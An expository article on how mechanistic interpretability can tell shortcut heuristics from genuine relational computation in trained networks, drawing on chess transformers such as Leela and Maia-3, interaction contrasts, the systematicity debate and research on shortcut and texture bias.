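# Telling shortcut heuristics from relational computation inside trained neural networks

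## Networks, relational tasks and the tools for looking inside

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. Engineers write the training procedure, but not the steps the trained network follows to answer a question, and a high test score does not show what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them from the weights and from the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network produces on a particular input.

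In a relational task, the right answer depends on how two or more things relate to each other, not on any one of them alone. Examples include judging whether two shapes are the same or whether one sentence follows from another. A network can get the answers right by working out the relation, but it can also get many of them right by using a simpler cue that usually accompanies the right answer.

Suppose a chess network playing White moves its knight from d5 to e7. Black's king stands on g8, hemmed in by its own pawns and rook, Black's queen stands on c8, and no black piece guards e7. A knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, so from e7 it attacks both king and queen, which chess players call a fork. The king has to move away, and the knight then takes the queen. The network may have worked out both attacks from the squares of the three pieces. Or training may have left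 it with a rule that gives high scores to knight moves towards a crowded king, because such moves often turned out well in the games it learned from. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) draws a related contrast at a higher level, where the shortcut is to play forks because of their geometric pattern on the current board, and the alternative, which takes more computation, is to work out the moves that follow.

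Relational computation is internal processing that combines information about the related things and produces a result the network uses for its answer. A cue is a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer but is not the relation in question, such as the crowding around the king. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue. "Heuristic" is a broader term for any rule that requires less computation than the full method and is often right.

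The difference matters in practice because the two kinds of processing give the same results on familiar data but different results on unfamiliar data. If Black's queen were on b8 instead of c8, the knight on e7 would still attack the king but not the queen, and the move would win nothing. A network that computes both attacks would then score the move lower, while a network that relies on crowding would not, because the king is just as crowded as before. If such positions are very rare in the test games, the two networks will have almost the same test results. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include the need for a guarantee that holds beyond the kinds of input tested among the situations where behavioural tests are not enough.

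### What a transformer does with its input

Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer divides its input into pieces and gives each piece a position. The pieces are words or parts of words in a language model, small patches of the image in a vision model, and the 64 squares of the board in the chess networks. Each position has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which at first encodes little more than the piece of input at that position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to every vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

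A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron"). If h(ℓ−1) stands for the residual stream as it enters layer ℓ, Barez and colleagues write the layer's work, leaving aside some rescaling, as:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

So the stream at any depth equals the input vectors plus everything the components up to that depth have added, which is why it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

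The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed at every position. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, uses them to mix content from those positions, and adds the mixture to the position that made the query. If the knight's square gives the queen's square a weight of 0.5, half of the mixture comes from the queen's square. In most language models a position can draw only on earlier positions, but in the chess networks every square can draw on every other.

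The feed-forward part processes each position separately, using the same weights for each. As Litman (2026) points out in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?*, attention is therefore the only place where information passes between squares. Any fact about the knight, king and queen together has to pass through at least one attention head.

After the last layer, an output stage turns the vectors into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. Softmax, the usual way to convert logits to probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. An answer whose logit is one higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable.

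### Chess networks that choose a move in one pass

Chess suits this research because people have written chess programs by hand for decades, so they know what reasoning inside a chess network might look like. Two networks matter most here.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine. In tournaments it relies on a search program that tries out thousands of continuations, while a neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning. The interpretability studies use only the policy network, the part that proposes moves. Given a position, it computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass through its layers. It plays well even without search. According to Jenner and colleagues, a bot that used only a slightly smaller Leela policy network held ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well short of the best humans but far ahead of most amateurs.

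Their version has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, about 109 million weights, and a vector of 768 numbers per square. The input for each square contains twelve yes-or-no entries, one for each type of piece in each colour, and a few entries for other information, such as castling rights. Another 64 entries mark the squares that some type of piece could reach from this one in a single move, so the network does not have to learn the board's geometry from scratch. Leela originally took in the last eight board states too. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current one, because anyone editing a board for an experiment would otherwise have to invent a matching history. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), uses the same retrained version.

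Leela outputs a 64 by 64 table of logits, one for moving a piece from each square to each other square, and removes the illegal moves. Each logit depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, which are d5 and e7 for the fork above. The black king and queen are on other squares, so if their positions affect this logit, attention heads must have carried that information to d5 or e7 in an earlier layer. Much of the research into how chess networks work uses this fact.

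Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained Maia-3 on blitz games from Lichess to predict the move that a person of a given strength would play. The largest model in the family predicts the human's move in 57.1% of test positions. The input for each square is 352 numbers, made up of twelve piece entries for the current position and for each of the seven before it, plus two strings of 128 numbers that encode the players' ratings. The output is again a from-square-to-square table, with some additions for pawn promotion, and Maia-3 also plays from a single pass. Unlike Leela, which learned to match the moves that a search program preferred, Maia-3 learned to match the moves that people played, including their blunders.

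Both networks add a term computed from the whole board to their attention scores. In an example from Monroe and colleagues, the ordinary part of the score picks out important pieces, and the extra term picks out squares a rook's move away from a white rook. Their sum directs attention from the rook's square to a black knight that the rook might attack.

### Chess terms

A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it. Under the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, this holds even if the attacker cannot legally move because moving would expose its own king. Whether a knight gives check therefore depends only on the knight's square and the king's square.

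A piece is pinned when it stands between an enemy rook, bishop or queen and a more valuable piece of its own side, so that moving it would expose the more valuable piece to capture. A sacrifice gives up material on purpose for a larger gain later. In one position that Jenner and colleagues use, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and delivers checkmate.

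That position is also a typical puzzle. Chess puzzles of the sort used in these studies have a single winning line, called the principal variation. At each of the solver's turns one move is clearly best, though Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) note in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the alternatives need not lose. Researchers like such puzzles because the right answer is not in dispute. Sources count the moves differently. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists about 3.25 million puzzles as taking two moves to win, counting only the solver's moves. Jenner and colleagues count both sides' moves, so the same puzzle has three, and "the third move" is the solver's second.

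Elo ratings express playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about three points out of four. Human ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, though they vary between sites and federations.

### Four tools

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort the field's methods by whether the researcher only observes a network, as with probes and the logit lens, or also interferes with it, as with ablation and activation patching.

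A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. To look for the fork, one could collect the vector at the knight's landing square after the sixth layer in several thousand positions, label each position by whether the knight would attack a queen from there, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the vector. The most common kind, the linear probe, uses a weighted sum plus a constant. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on positions held back from the fitting, which must be compared with a baseline. When Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the square where the third move of a puzzle would land, it was right 92% of the time on Leela's activations and 15% of the time on those of a copy with random weights.

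The logit lens takes the residual stream partway through the network and feeds it directly to the output stage. This gives a complete set of logits at each depth, so one can follow the score of a single move from layer to layer. Leela needs an adapted version because it rescales the residual stream in every layer. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set to zero whatever the later layers would have added but kept their rescaling. They then ran a tournament between the resulting players, one for each depth. The player that used only the input, before any layer, had an Elo rating of 351. The rating was 993 at the sixth layer and only 1117 at the twelfth, then rose steeply to 2268 at the output. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the lens to language models working through a chain of arithmetic steps. It treats a correct value that emerges gradually as consistent with step-by-step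 work, and one that appears unusually early as a possible sign of a shortcut.

In an ablation, researchers disable a component and measure how much worse the network performs. They set the output of an attention head to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and let the rest of the calculation run. Barez and colleagues express the loss as one minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. A score of 0 means that the component made no difference on the task, and a score of 1 means that performance fell to zero. The target can be as small as a single attention weight between two squares. Interpreting the loss is harder. One head in Maia-3 was taken for a fork detector until *Fork around and find out* (2026), the last post in Litman's series, concluded that it grades knight moves by how much they threaten.

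Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the network with its counterpart from a run on an input that differs in some chosen detail. The two inputs might be the fork position with the queen on c8 and the same position with the queen on b8. The researcher runs the network on the altered board and stores its activations, then runs it on the original board and overwrites the activation at one square and one layer with the stored one. The rest of the run proceeds as normal. If the score of the knight move drops, the network was using something in the overwritten activation that depended on where the queen stood. Repeating this for every square and layer shows where the difference between the two boards matters at each depth. Unlike an ablation, which removes everything a component carries, a patch changes only what differs between the two boards.

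The result is the score on the original board minus the score after the patch. For chess moves, the score is usually the log odds of the correct move, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other moves. Jenner and colleagues measured an average drop of 1.88 for one kind of square in Leela. A drop of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

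## What makes a computation relational

### Shortcuts, heuristics and memorised answers

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut by which tests it passes and which it fails. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes swapped positions, so it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

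Rules that classify the training pictures correctly can still differ on new ones. An overfitted rule fails even on new pictures from the same source. The simplest example is memorising each training picture. A shortcut works on new pictures from the same source but fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule, here judging by shape, works on both kinds of new picture.

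A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a network trained on that data may or may not use it as a shortcut. Position is linked to shape in the star and moon pictures, but a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut because it applies the same small filters all over the picture.

Some heuristics are not shortcuts. For example, a chess program that saves time by searching every line of play only three moves deep uses a heuristic, but it computes the real consequences of those moves rather than relying on a cue.

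Geirhos and colleagues grant that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. The intended rule is less open to dispute in relational tasks, because the question specifies the relation. But their definition of a shortcut covers only behaviour, so it doesn't describe the internal processing a network uses when it isn't taking a shortcut.

### Three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) distinguishes properties, such as being black, which a thing has by itself, from relations, such as being inside, which hold between one thing and another. For some relations, the properties of the separate things determine whether the relation holds. For example, the Scottish mountain Ben Vorlich is taller than its neighbour Ben Vane because Ben Vorlich is 3,094 feet high and Ben Vane is 3,002. Some philosophers conclude that "taller than" is nothing beyond the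 heights. One reply is that the heights determine which mountain is taller only because one number is greater than the other, and "greater than" is also a relation.

The reply applies to networks whether or not it is right as metaphysics. A network may store the heights of two mountains in separate vectors at different positions. Together, the vectors determine which mountain is taller, but the network has not yet compared them.

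A network computes a relation in the full sense when its processing meets three conditions. First, the result depends on the related things jointly, so the effect of changing one depends on what the other is. Second, the processing works just as well when other things are substituted for them. Third, the network uses the result to produce its answer.

Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. A network that has stored an answer for each pair of objects in its training set depends on both objects and uses the result, but it has no stored answer for a new object. Or suppose that matching pairs in some collection of pictures tend to have a large object on the left. A rule that answers "same" whenever the left object is large will work equally well on new shapes, and it may determine the network's answer, but it depends on only one of the objects.

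The remaining possibility is that a network makes the comparison correctly but bases its answer on something else. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses. They also caution that a component can affect the answer without performing the operation a researcher has in mind.

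### Why two separate scores cannot detect sameness

A small proof with two colours shows what joint dependence demands. Two objects stand side by side, each either red (R) or blue (B), and the network has to answer "same" or "different". Suppose it gives the left object a score g and the right object a score h, adds them, and answers "same" if the total is above zero and "different" if it is below. To be right about all four possible pictures, it needs:

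g(R) + h(R) > 0

g(B) + h(B) > 0

g(R) + h(B) < 0

g(B) + h(R) < 0

Adding the top two lines gives g(R) + h(R) + g(B) + h(B) > 0. Adding the bottom two gives a negative value for the same sum. The sum can't be both positive and negative, so no such scores exist.

The proof puts no limit on how g and h work. Each could be the output of a network with a billion weights, and the result would still hold as long as g and h are combined only by adding them at the end. It also holds if the cut-off isn't zero, because subtracting the cut-off from g gives an equivalent test with a cut-off of zero. Adding more colours doesn't change the result either, since any two of them already produce the contradiction.

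At some step, the network must do more than add the two objects' contributions. Multiplying them is enough. If red is +1 and blue is −1, the product is +1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mixed one. Attention heads multiply queries by keys, so a transformer can do this.

Having such a step does not guarantee a general comparison, as Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, show for a simpler class of model. Kernel models pass the input through a fixed transformation and train only a weighted sum of what comes out. Very wide networks behave much like them under certain conditions. The theorem assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many items they share. For a pair of items z₁ and z₂ from the training set, the model's output then has the form:

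f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term is specific to that pair, and it allows the model to fit any training set, including one about sameness. For a pair outside the training set, the term is missing and only f₁ + f₂ is left, the sum of separate scores from the proof.

One task divides six items into two hidden groups, and the model has to judge whether two items belong together. If it learns that A belongs with B and B belongs with C, it should infer that A belongs with C. The theorem shows that kernel models cannot make this inference. The same models can learn an ordering, and infer that A ranks above C from A above B and B above C, because an ordering requires only a separate score for each item. The theorem does not cover networks that change their internal features during training, so it does not show that a transformer must fail at judging sameness.

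### The interaction contrast

The proof also suggests a measurement called the interaction contrast, which is the score with both factors present, minus the scores with each alone, plus the score with neither. For example, a knight on e7 attacks g8 and c8. An experimenter could score the knight's move to e7 on four boards, with the black king on g8 or elsewhere and the black queen on c8 or elsewhere. Suppose the move's logit is 0.5 with neither piece in place, 1.2 with only the king, 2.0 with only the queen, and 4.1 with both. The contrast is 4.1 − 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 1.4. The king alone adds 0.7 and the queen alone adds 1.5, so if their effects simply added, the logit for the full fork would be 2.7. The actual logit is 1.4 higher. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured the contrast for knight forks in real networks.

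For the two colours, the contrast is s(R,R) − s(R,B) − s(B,R) + s(B,B), where s is the score for "same". A network that classifies all four pictures correctly must have a positive contrast, because the two added scores are above zero and the two subtracted scores are below zero. If s(x,y) is a sum of separate scores for x and y, the contrast is exactly zero.

For other relations, a zero contrast proves much less. A fork of king and queen requires attacks on both pieces. Suppose a network gives one point for each attack and recognises a fork when the total exceeds 1.5. It will always be right, although the contrast of the points is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Similarly, a network can compute "taller than" by subtracting one height from the other and checking whether the result is above zero. In both cases, the effect of one input depends on the other only through the cut-off, so a researcher who measures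 the score before the cut-off will find no interaction.

The choice of scale matters as well. Suppose that each of two factors adds exactly 2 to the log odds of a move. The contrast in log odds is then zero, but the contrast in probabilities depends on the starting point:

| Scale | Neither | One factor | Other factor | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds, starting at −4 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
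| The same as probabilities | 1.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 50% | +28 points |
| Log odds, starting at 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The same as probabilities | 50% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28 points |

When effects are measured in probabilities, the same two factors seem to strengthen each other if the network gives a move a low probability and to weaken each other if that probability is already high.

Rohrer and Arslan warn in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions in psychology experiments can also appear or disappear with the choice of scale, for instance when outcomes are yes or no, or when scores cluster near the top or bottom of a range. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues reviewed textbooks and journal articles, surveyed students and faculty, and found that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of the problem.

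According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, an order-preserving change of scale can remove an interaction if the lines on its graph do not cross, but not if they do. Sameness produces a crossing, because changing the right object from red to blue lowers the score for "same" when the left object is red and raises it when the left object is blue. A chess fork need not produce one, because attacking the queen improves a move whether or not the knight also attacks the king. A positive contrast for forks is therefore weaker evidence than a crossing, and it holds only for the scale used to measure it. Using logits at least avoids the distortion added by the final softmax.

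### Systematicity

A stored answer for each pair also produces a positive contrast, because that is what the term f₁₂ does. To tell a comparison from a collection of stored pairs, one has to substitute new items.

Cognitive scientists have argued about a closely related property, systematicity, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) made it the centre of a case against neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", whereas someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other. They thought the same held for animals. It would be odd to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one where the triangle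 is larger.

Their explanation was that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental operations work on the arrangement. A system built that way can have the second thought if it can have the first. They argued that nothing in the design of a neural network ensures that it can have both. They allowed that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, but argued that the symbols would then explain why it can have both thoughts.

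Researchers soon proposed networks as counterexamples. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several and finds it generally unclear whether they meet the challenge. The recent dispute concerns a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in *Nature* in 2023. They trained it on many small artificial languages, in which some invented words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the previous disc three times. They wanted the network to be able to learn another language of this kind from a few examples.

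Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, retested the best version of this network on 100 random strings. It interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of colours to words, 24 under some assignments, and 25 under none. It could handle one pattern of three operations when the same colour filled all three slots. With a different colour in the first slot, it gave the intended output for only 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, and for 2,785 when the experimenters shuffled the order of the examples. A system that works on the arrangement alone should do equally well whatever the choice of colour or the order of the examples.

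Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) had taken a more favourable view of networks in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. They argue that people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, world knowledge interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. When they compare networks with what people actually do, they find that the remaining gap is "smaller than ever before". Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network on the new strings, but they did not test people.

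The disagreement is partly about what would count as an answer. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasises that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant systematicity as a property of representations, and that they wanted to know why there are no minds that can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Good behaviour alone cannot explain this. But we don't need such an explanation to decide whether a particular network computes a relation. We need to know whether the network applies the same processing to new things, which it can do even if its design didn't guarantee it.

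### Cases that strain the definition

A lookup table that covers every pair is the hardest case to distinguish from relational computation by behaviour. If a network stores the correct answer for all 36 ordered pairs of six objects, it is never wrong, so no test of its answers on those objects can distinguish it from a network that compares them. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe a language with just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, and remark that a plain list is probably the most efficient way to implement it. However, the list doesn't explain why the language contains all four sentences. Adding a seventh object would require 13 more entries in the table, while a network that compares objects would need none once it could tell the new object from the others. A complete table has therefore memorised the relation, and it fails the substitution condition even when no test of its answers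 can show this.

A rule can also meet all three conditions and still be a shortcut. Suppose a network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it answers yes when the two share most of their words. Word overlap depends on both sentences jointly, it works for words that never appeared in training, and the network uses it. But "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge", even though the two sentences contain the same words. The network computes a relation between the sentences, but that relation is not entailment. A cue in a single sentence, like the key words that Geirhos and colleagues mention in connection with this task, would fail the condition of joint dependence, but an interaction contrast would not expose word overlap. "Relational" therefore has to mean relational with respect to a named relation, and an experimenter has to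 vary that relation while holding the rival one fixed.

A size limit can also make it harder to tell whether a computation is relational. Imagine a network that follows chains such as A = B, B = C, C = D without error, one link per layer, and fails when the chain has more links than the network has layers. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish a program from the memory it runs in. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can get more memory, in the form of tape, without any change to its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself, which they counted against networks. This limit hardly makes the chain-following a shortcut, because the network works out the relation exactly within its range. It should also fail in a recognisable pattern, getting short chains right and only long ones wrong.

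Goodale and Mascarenhas found a different pattern in Lake and Baroni's network, which had been trained only on operations with outputs two to eight discs long. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, but not nine times or once, even though repeating a disc once only means copying it. When they trained a new version without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either. Lack of room might explain the failure at nine but not the failures at one and four, which suggest that the network learned each length separately.

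Everyday language misleads most about expert intuition, because a judgment we might call mere pattern recognition can be relational even if it is fast and involves no deliberate steps. Suppose a strong player sees the fork on e7 at a glance, without working through any moves. Practice may have built a fast routine that takes in the squares of the knight, king and queen together, or a feeling for the kind of position where forks tend to occur. Moving the queen to b8 would distinguish the two, just as it would in a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow for something similar in animals. A conspicuous configuration, such as the outline of a predator, may act on an animal as a single whole, and they think it reasonable in such cases to doubt that the animal represents the parts.

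### The objection that everything is a heuristic

One objection would make all of this pointless. It runs as follows:

1. A trained network has finitely many weights, and on a real computer it can receive only finitely many different inputs.
2. A long enough list of narrow rules, each of the form "if the input has these features, add this much to that answer", can reproduce any fixed response to finitely many inputs.
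3. Such a list is a bag of heuristics.
4. So every network is a bag of heuristics, including any that supposedly computes a relation.
5. A description that fits every network cannot separate one kind of network from another, so the distinction is empty.

The first two premises are true, the second trivially, because the list may contain one rule for each input. The problems are in the third premise and the step from it to the fourth. A list that could reproduce what a network does is no evidence that the network contains the list, and the network often could not contain it. For example, a table for deciding whether two codes of 20 binary digits match needs an entry for every pair of codes, which is 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion. That is too many for Leela's 109 million weights to store. A comparison needs only 20 small checks, one for each digit, and a step that combines them.

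A defender of the objection can reply that the 20 checks are narrow rules too, but so is every step of any algorithm when examined closely enough. The checks together make a comparison because every pair of codes goes through the same 20, and none is specific to any one pair. Griffiths and colleagues make a related point using David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses. In their view, a symbolic description can accurately capture the problem even if the network's procedure is less tidy. A network made of small rules can therefore still compute a relation.

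This answer works only if we can measure how widely the small rules are shared, and one way to do that is to test generalisation. The 51 strings out of 100 are one such measurement, and the differences between colours in the same experiments are another. On the pattern with a different colour in the first slot, Lake and Baroni's network was right 62% of the time when it had to generalise to green and 16% of the time when it had to generalise to yellow. A network that treated colours as interchangeable would have scored about the same for both.

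A relational computation should also reuse the same internal component across different pairs of objects. Suppose researchers find a component that seems to carry the result "same" for red and blue objects. They can patch its activation from a matching pair into a run on a mixed pair, then do the same with green and yellow objects, or with squares and triangles. The patch should change the answer only for the component's own pair if the component belongs to a lookup-table entry, but for all the pairs if it belongs to a general comparison. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of procedure, in which researchers first state the operation they think a component performs and then derive what should and should not change.

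We should expect results between these extremes. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. A kernel model trained on each feature in each context can, in principle, answer correctly for new combinations of features by adding stored values for pairs of context and feature. This allows more reuse than a table of whole inputs but less than a general rule. The objection is right that this range has no sharp dividing line. Researchers have found large collections of narrow rules in real networks, and the informative questions about such a collection are how many cases each rule covers and what the network does with inputs that no rule covers.

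## Why networks prefer cheap cues, and whether those cues sit in early layers

Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For a question with two possible answers, let m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The usual loss for one example, the cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example pushes m up with a force of 1/(1 + e^m). This force is about 0.5 at the start of training, when m is near zero, and falls to about 0.007 by the time m reaches 5.

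Suppose a chess network learns early on to favour knight moves towards a crowded king, and this rule raises the margin m to 5 in most positions with a fork. Those positions then produce gradients about 75 times smaller than at the start, even though the network does not yet compute any attacks. Only positions where the rule gives the wrong answer still produce large gradients, and if they are rare, they add little to the total.

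*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". The experimenters brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, and a network trained on these photographs used only brightness. In an example from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small network learned a curved boundary between two classes of points on a plane, using both coordinates, when no straight line could separate them. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, other architectures and several standard remedies made no difference, but a penalty on large logits restored the curved boundary.

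Gradient starvation explains why a network is slow to learn the relation, but not why it keeps relying on the cue when the relation alone could bring the loss to zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced this reliance in a model that only computes a weighted sum. Each example had 300 numbers. The first, the cue, had the right sign in 90% of the training examples and was ten times as large as the second, which always gave the right answer. The other 298 were noise.

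The model correctly classified all 1,000 training examples, but less than 40% of new examples in which the cue usually had the wrong sign. It had used the cue for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the rest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and a cue ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight. Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence in neural networks. A perfect score on training examples where cue and answer disagree is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the relation.

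### Predictivity and availability

Both the size and the reliability of the cue mattered in that experiment. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, make a similar distinction between a feature's availability and its predictivity. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, and predictivity is the probability that a guess based on the feature alone is right.

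In one experiment, networks learned from synthetic data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable cue, which was made more available by scaling it up. When the cue was right 85% of the time but 64 times as large as the core feature, the networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would, and the excess grew with the number of layers. A second test used pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied more on the colour of the shape that covered more of the picture, even when that colour was less reliable.

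For a very wide network with one hidden layer, and under some simplifying approximations, they also derived a condition for this. Let a be the scale of a feature and μ the distance of each class's average from the dividing line, in standard deviations, so that a larger μ means higher predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the cue than to the core feature when

a(cue) × μ(cue) > a(core) × μ(core)

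A predictivity of 85% corresponds to a μ of 1.04 and 90% to a μ of 1.28, so the cue needs to be only about 1.24 times as large as the core feature. A linear network has no such bias towards availability.

Hermann and colleagues found a similar result with photographs in Waterbirds, a dataset that combines land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive and made the background more predictive in training. Accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background matched and fell where they didn't, by much more than the best statistical classifier would have shown. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the damage. Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that making a cue more predictive also raised its measured availability.

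Relations should usually be less available to a network than simple cues. Judging whether two objects have the same colour requires a step that combines information about both, while reading a cue such as the size of the left object does not. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks prefer features with a linear link to the answer over features that require a nonlinear transformation. We should therefore expect a network to learn the cue first when both are present, though it may still learn the relation.

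### Simplicity bias and texture bias

The idea that networks prefer simple rules began as an explanation of why they generalise well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that the same preference can do harm. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify examples using that feature. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled either the simplest feature or all the more complex ones together across examples and checked whether accuracy fell.

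In one dataset, each picture stacked a handwritten zero or one on a photograph of a car or a truck. Four well-known architectures used only the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect, although one of the architectures could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Small networks also used only the simple feature in artificial data and scored about 95%, the most that feature could give, although each complex feature could give 100%.

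Later work has qualified this picture. The circles and squares showed that a cue's availability depends on its size as well as its simplicity. Shortcut learning also depends on the loss. Puli and colleagues proved that their linear model would ignore the cue if training gave every example the same margin, and losses that encourage equal margins reduced shortcut learning in real vision and language tasks.

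Texture bias is the best-known case from computer vision. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and others tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered by shape, and the convolutional networks mostly by texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score as

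shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

This ratio excludes answers that match neither object, so a network that recognises very little can still have a high shape bias. The images are also imperfect because some of the supposed textures contain outlines of the objects they came from.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour instead of setting these cues against each other. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of small parts, and that modern architectures and training methods considerably reduce this reliance. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Following their criticism, *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes its own results on pictures with conflicting cues as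 a change in preference, not strictly in reliance.

### How reliable a cue has to be

Differences between fields suggest that the training data decide much of this. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this by controlling how often a texture matched the right answer. They laid one of ten textures over photographs of ten kinds of object, and the texture belonged to the object's class with probability p. If K is the number of classes, the texture tells a classifier this many bits about the answer:

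I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

With ten classes, I is zero at p = 0.1, where the texture matches only by chance, and 3.32 bits at p = 1, where the texture always identifies the class. The main experiment used a simple classifier trained on fixed features from six pretrained networks and on raw pixels. The table gives the averages. "Ordinary" test pictures had the same match rate as the training pictures, and in "conflict" pictures the object and the texture belonged to different classes.

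| Texture matches object | Information about the answer | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, conflict | Answers by texture, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 bits | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, degraded pictures | 3.32 bits | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

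Ordinary accuracy rises as conflict accuracy falls, so choosing a classifier by ordinary accuracy would select the one most dependent on texture. Conflict accuracy falls most between 75% and 100%, when the last exceptions disappear from the training data. Degrading the pictures did not help, because the texture still predicted the answer.

These classifiers show how easily a shortcut can form on existing features, but not what happens as a network develops. Park and colleagues tested this by training two convolutional networks from scratch. After training with a 10% match, the networks classified 30.5% of conflict pictures correctly, compared with 8.8% after training with a 75% match. Both were then trained on pictures with a highly predictive texture. After one pass through those pictures, the 30.5% had fallen to 4.7%, and after 48 passes every network classified by texture alone, so an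 early period without a reliable cue gave no lasting protection.

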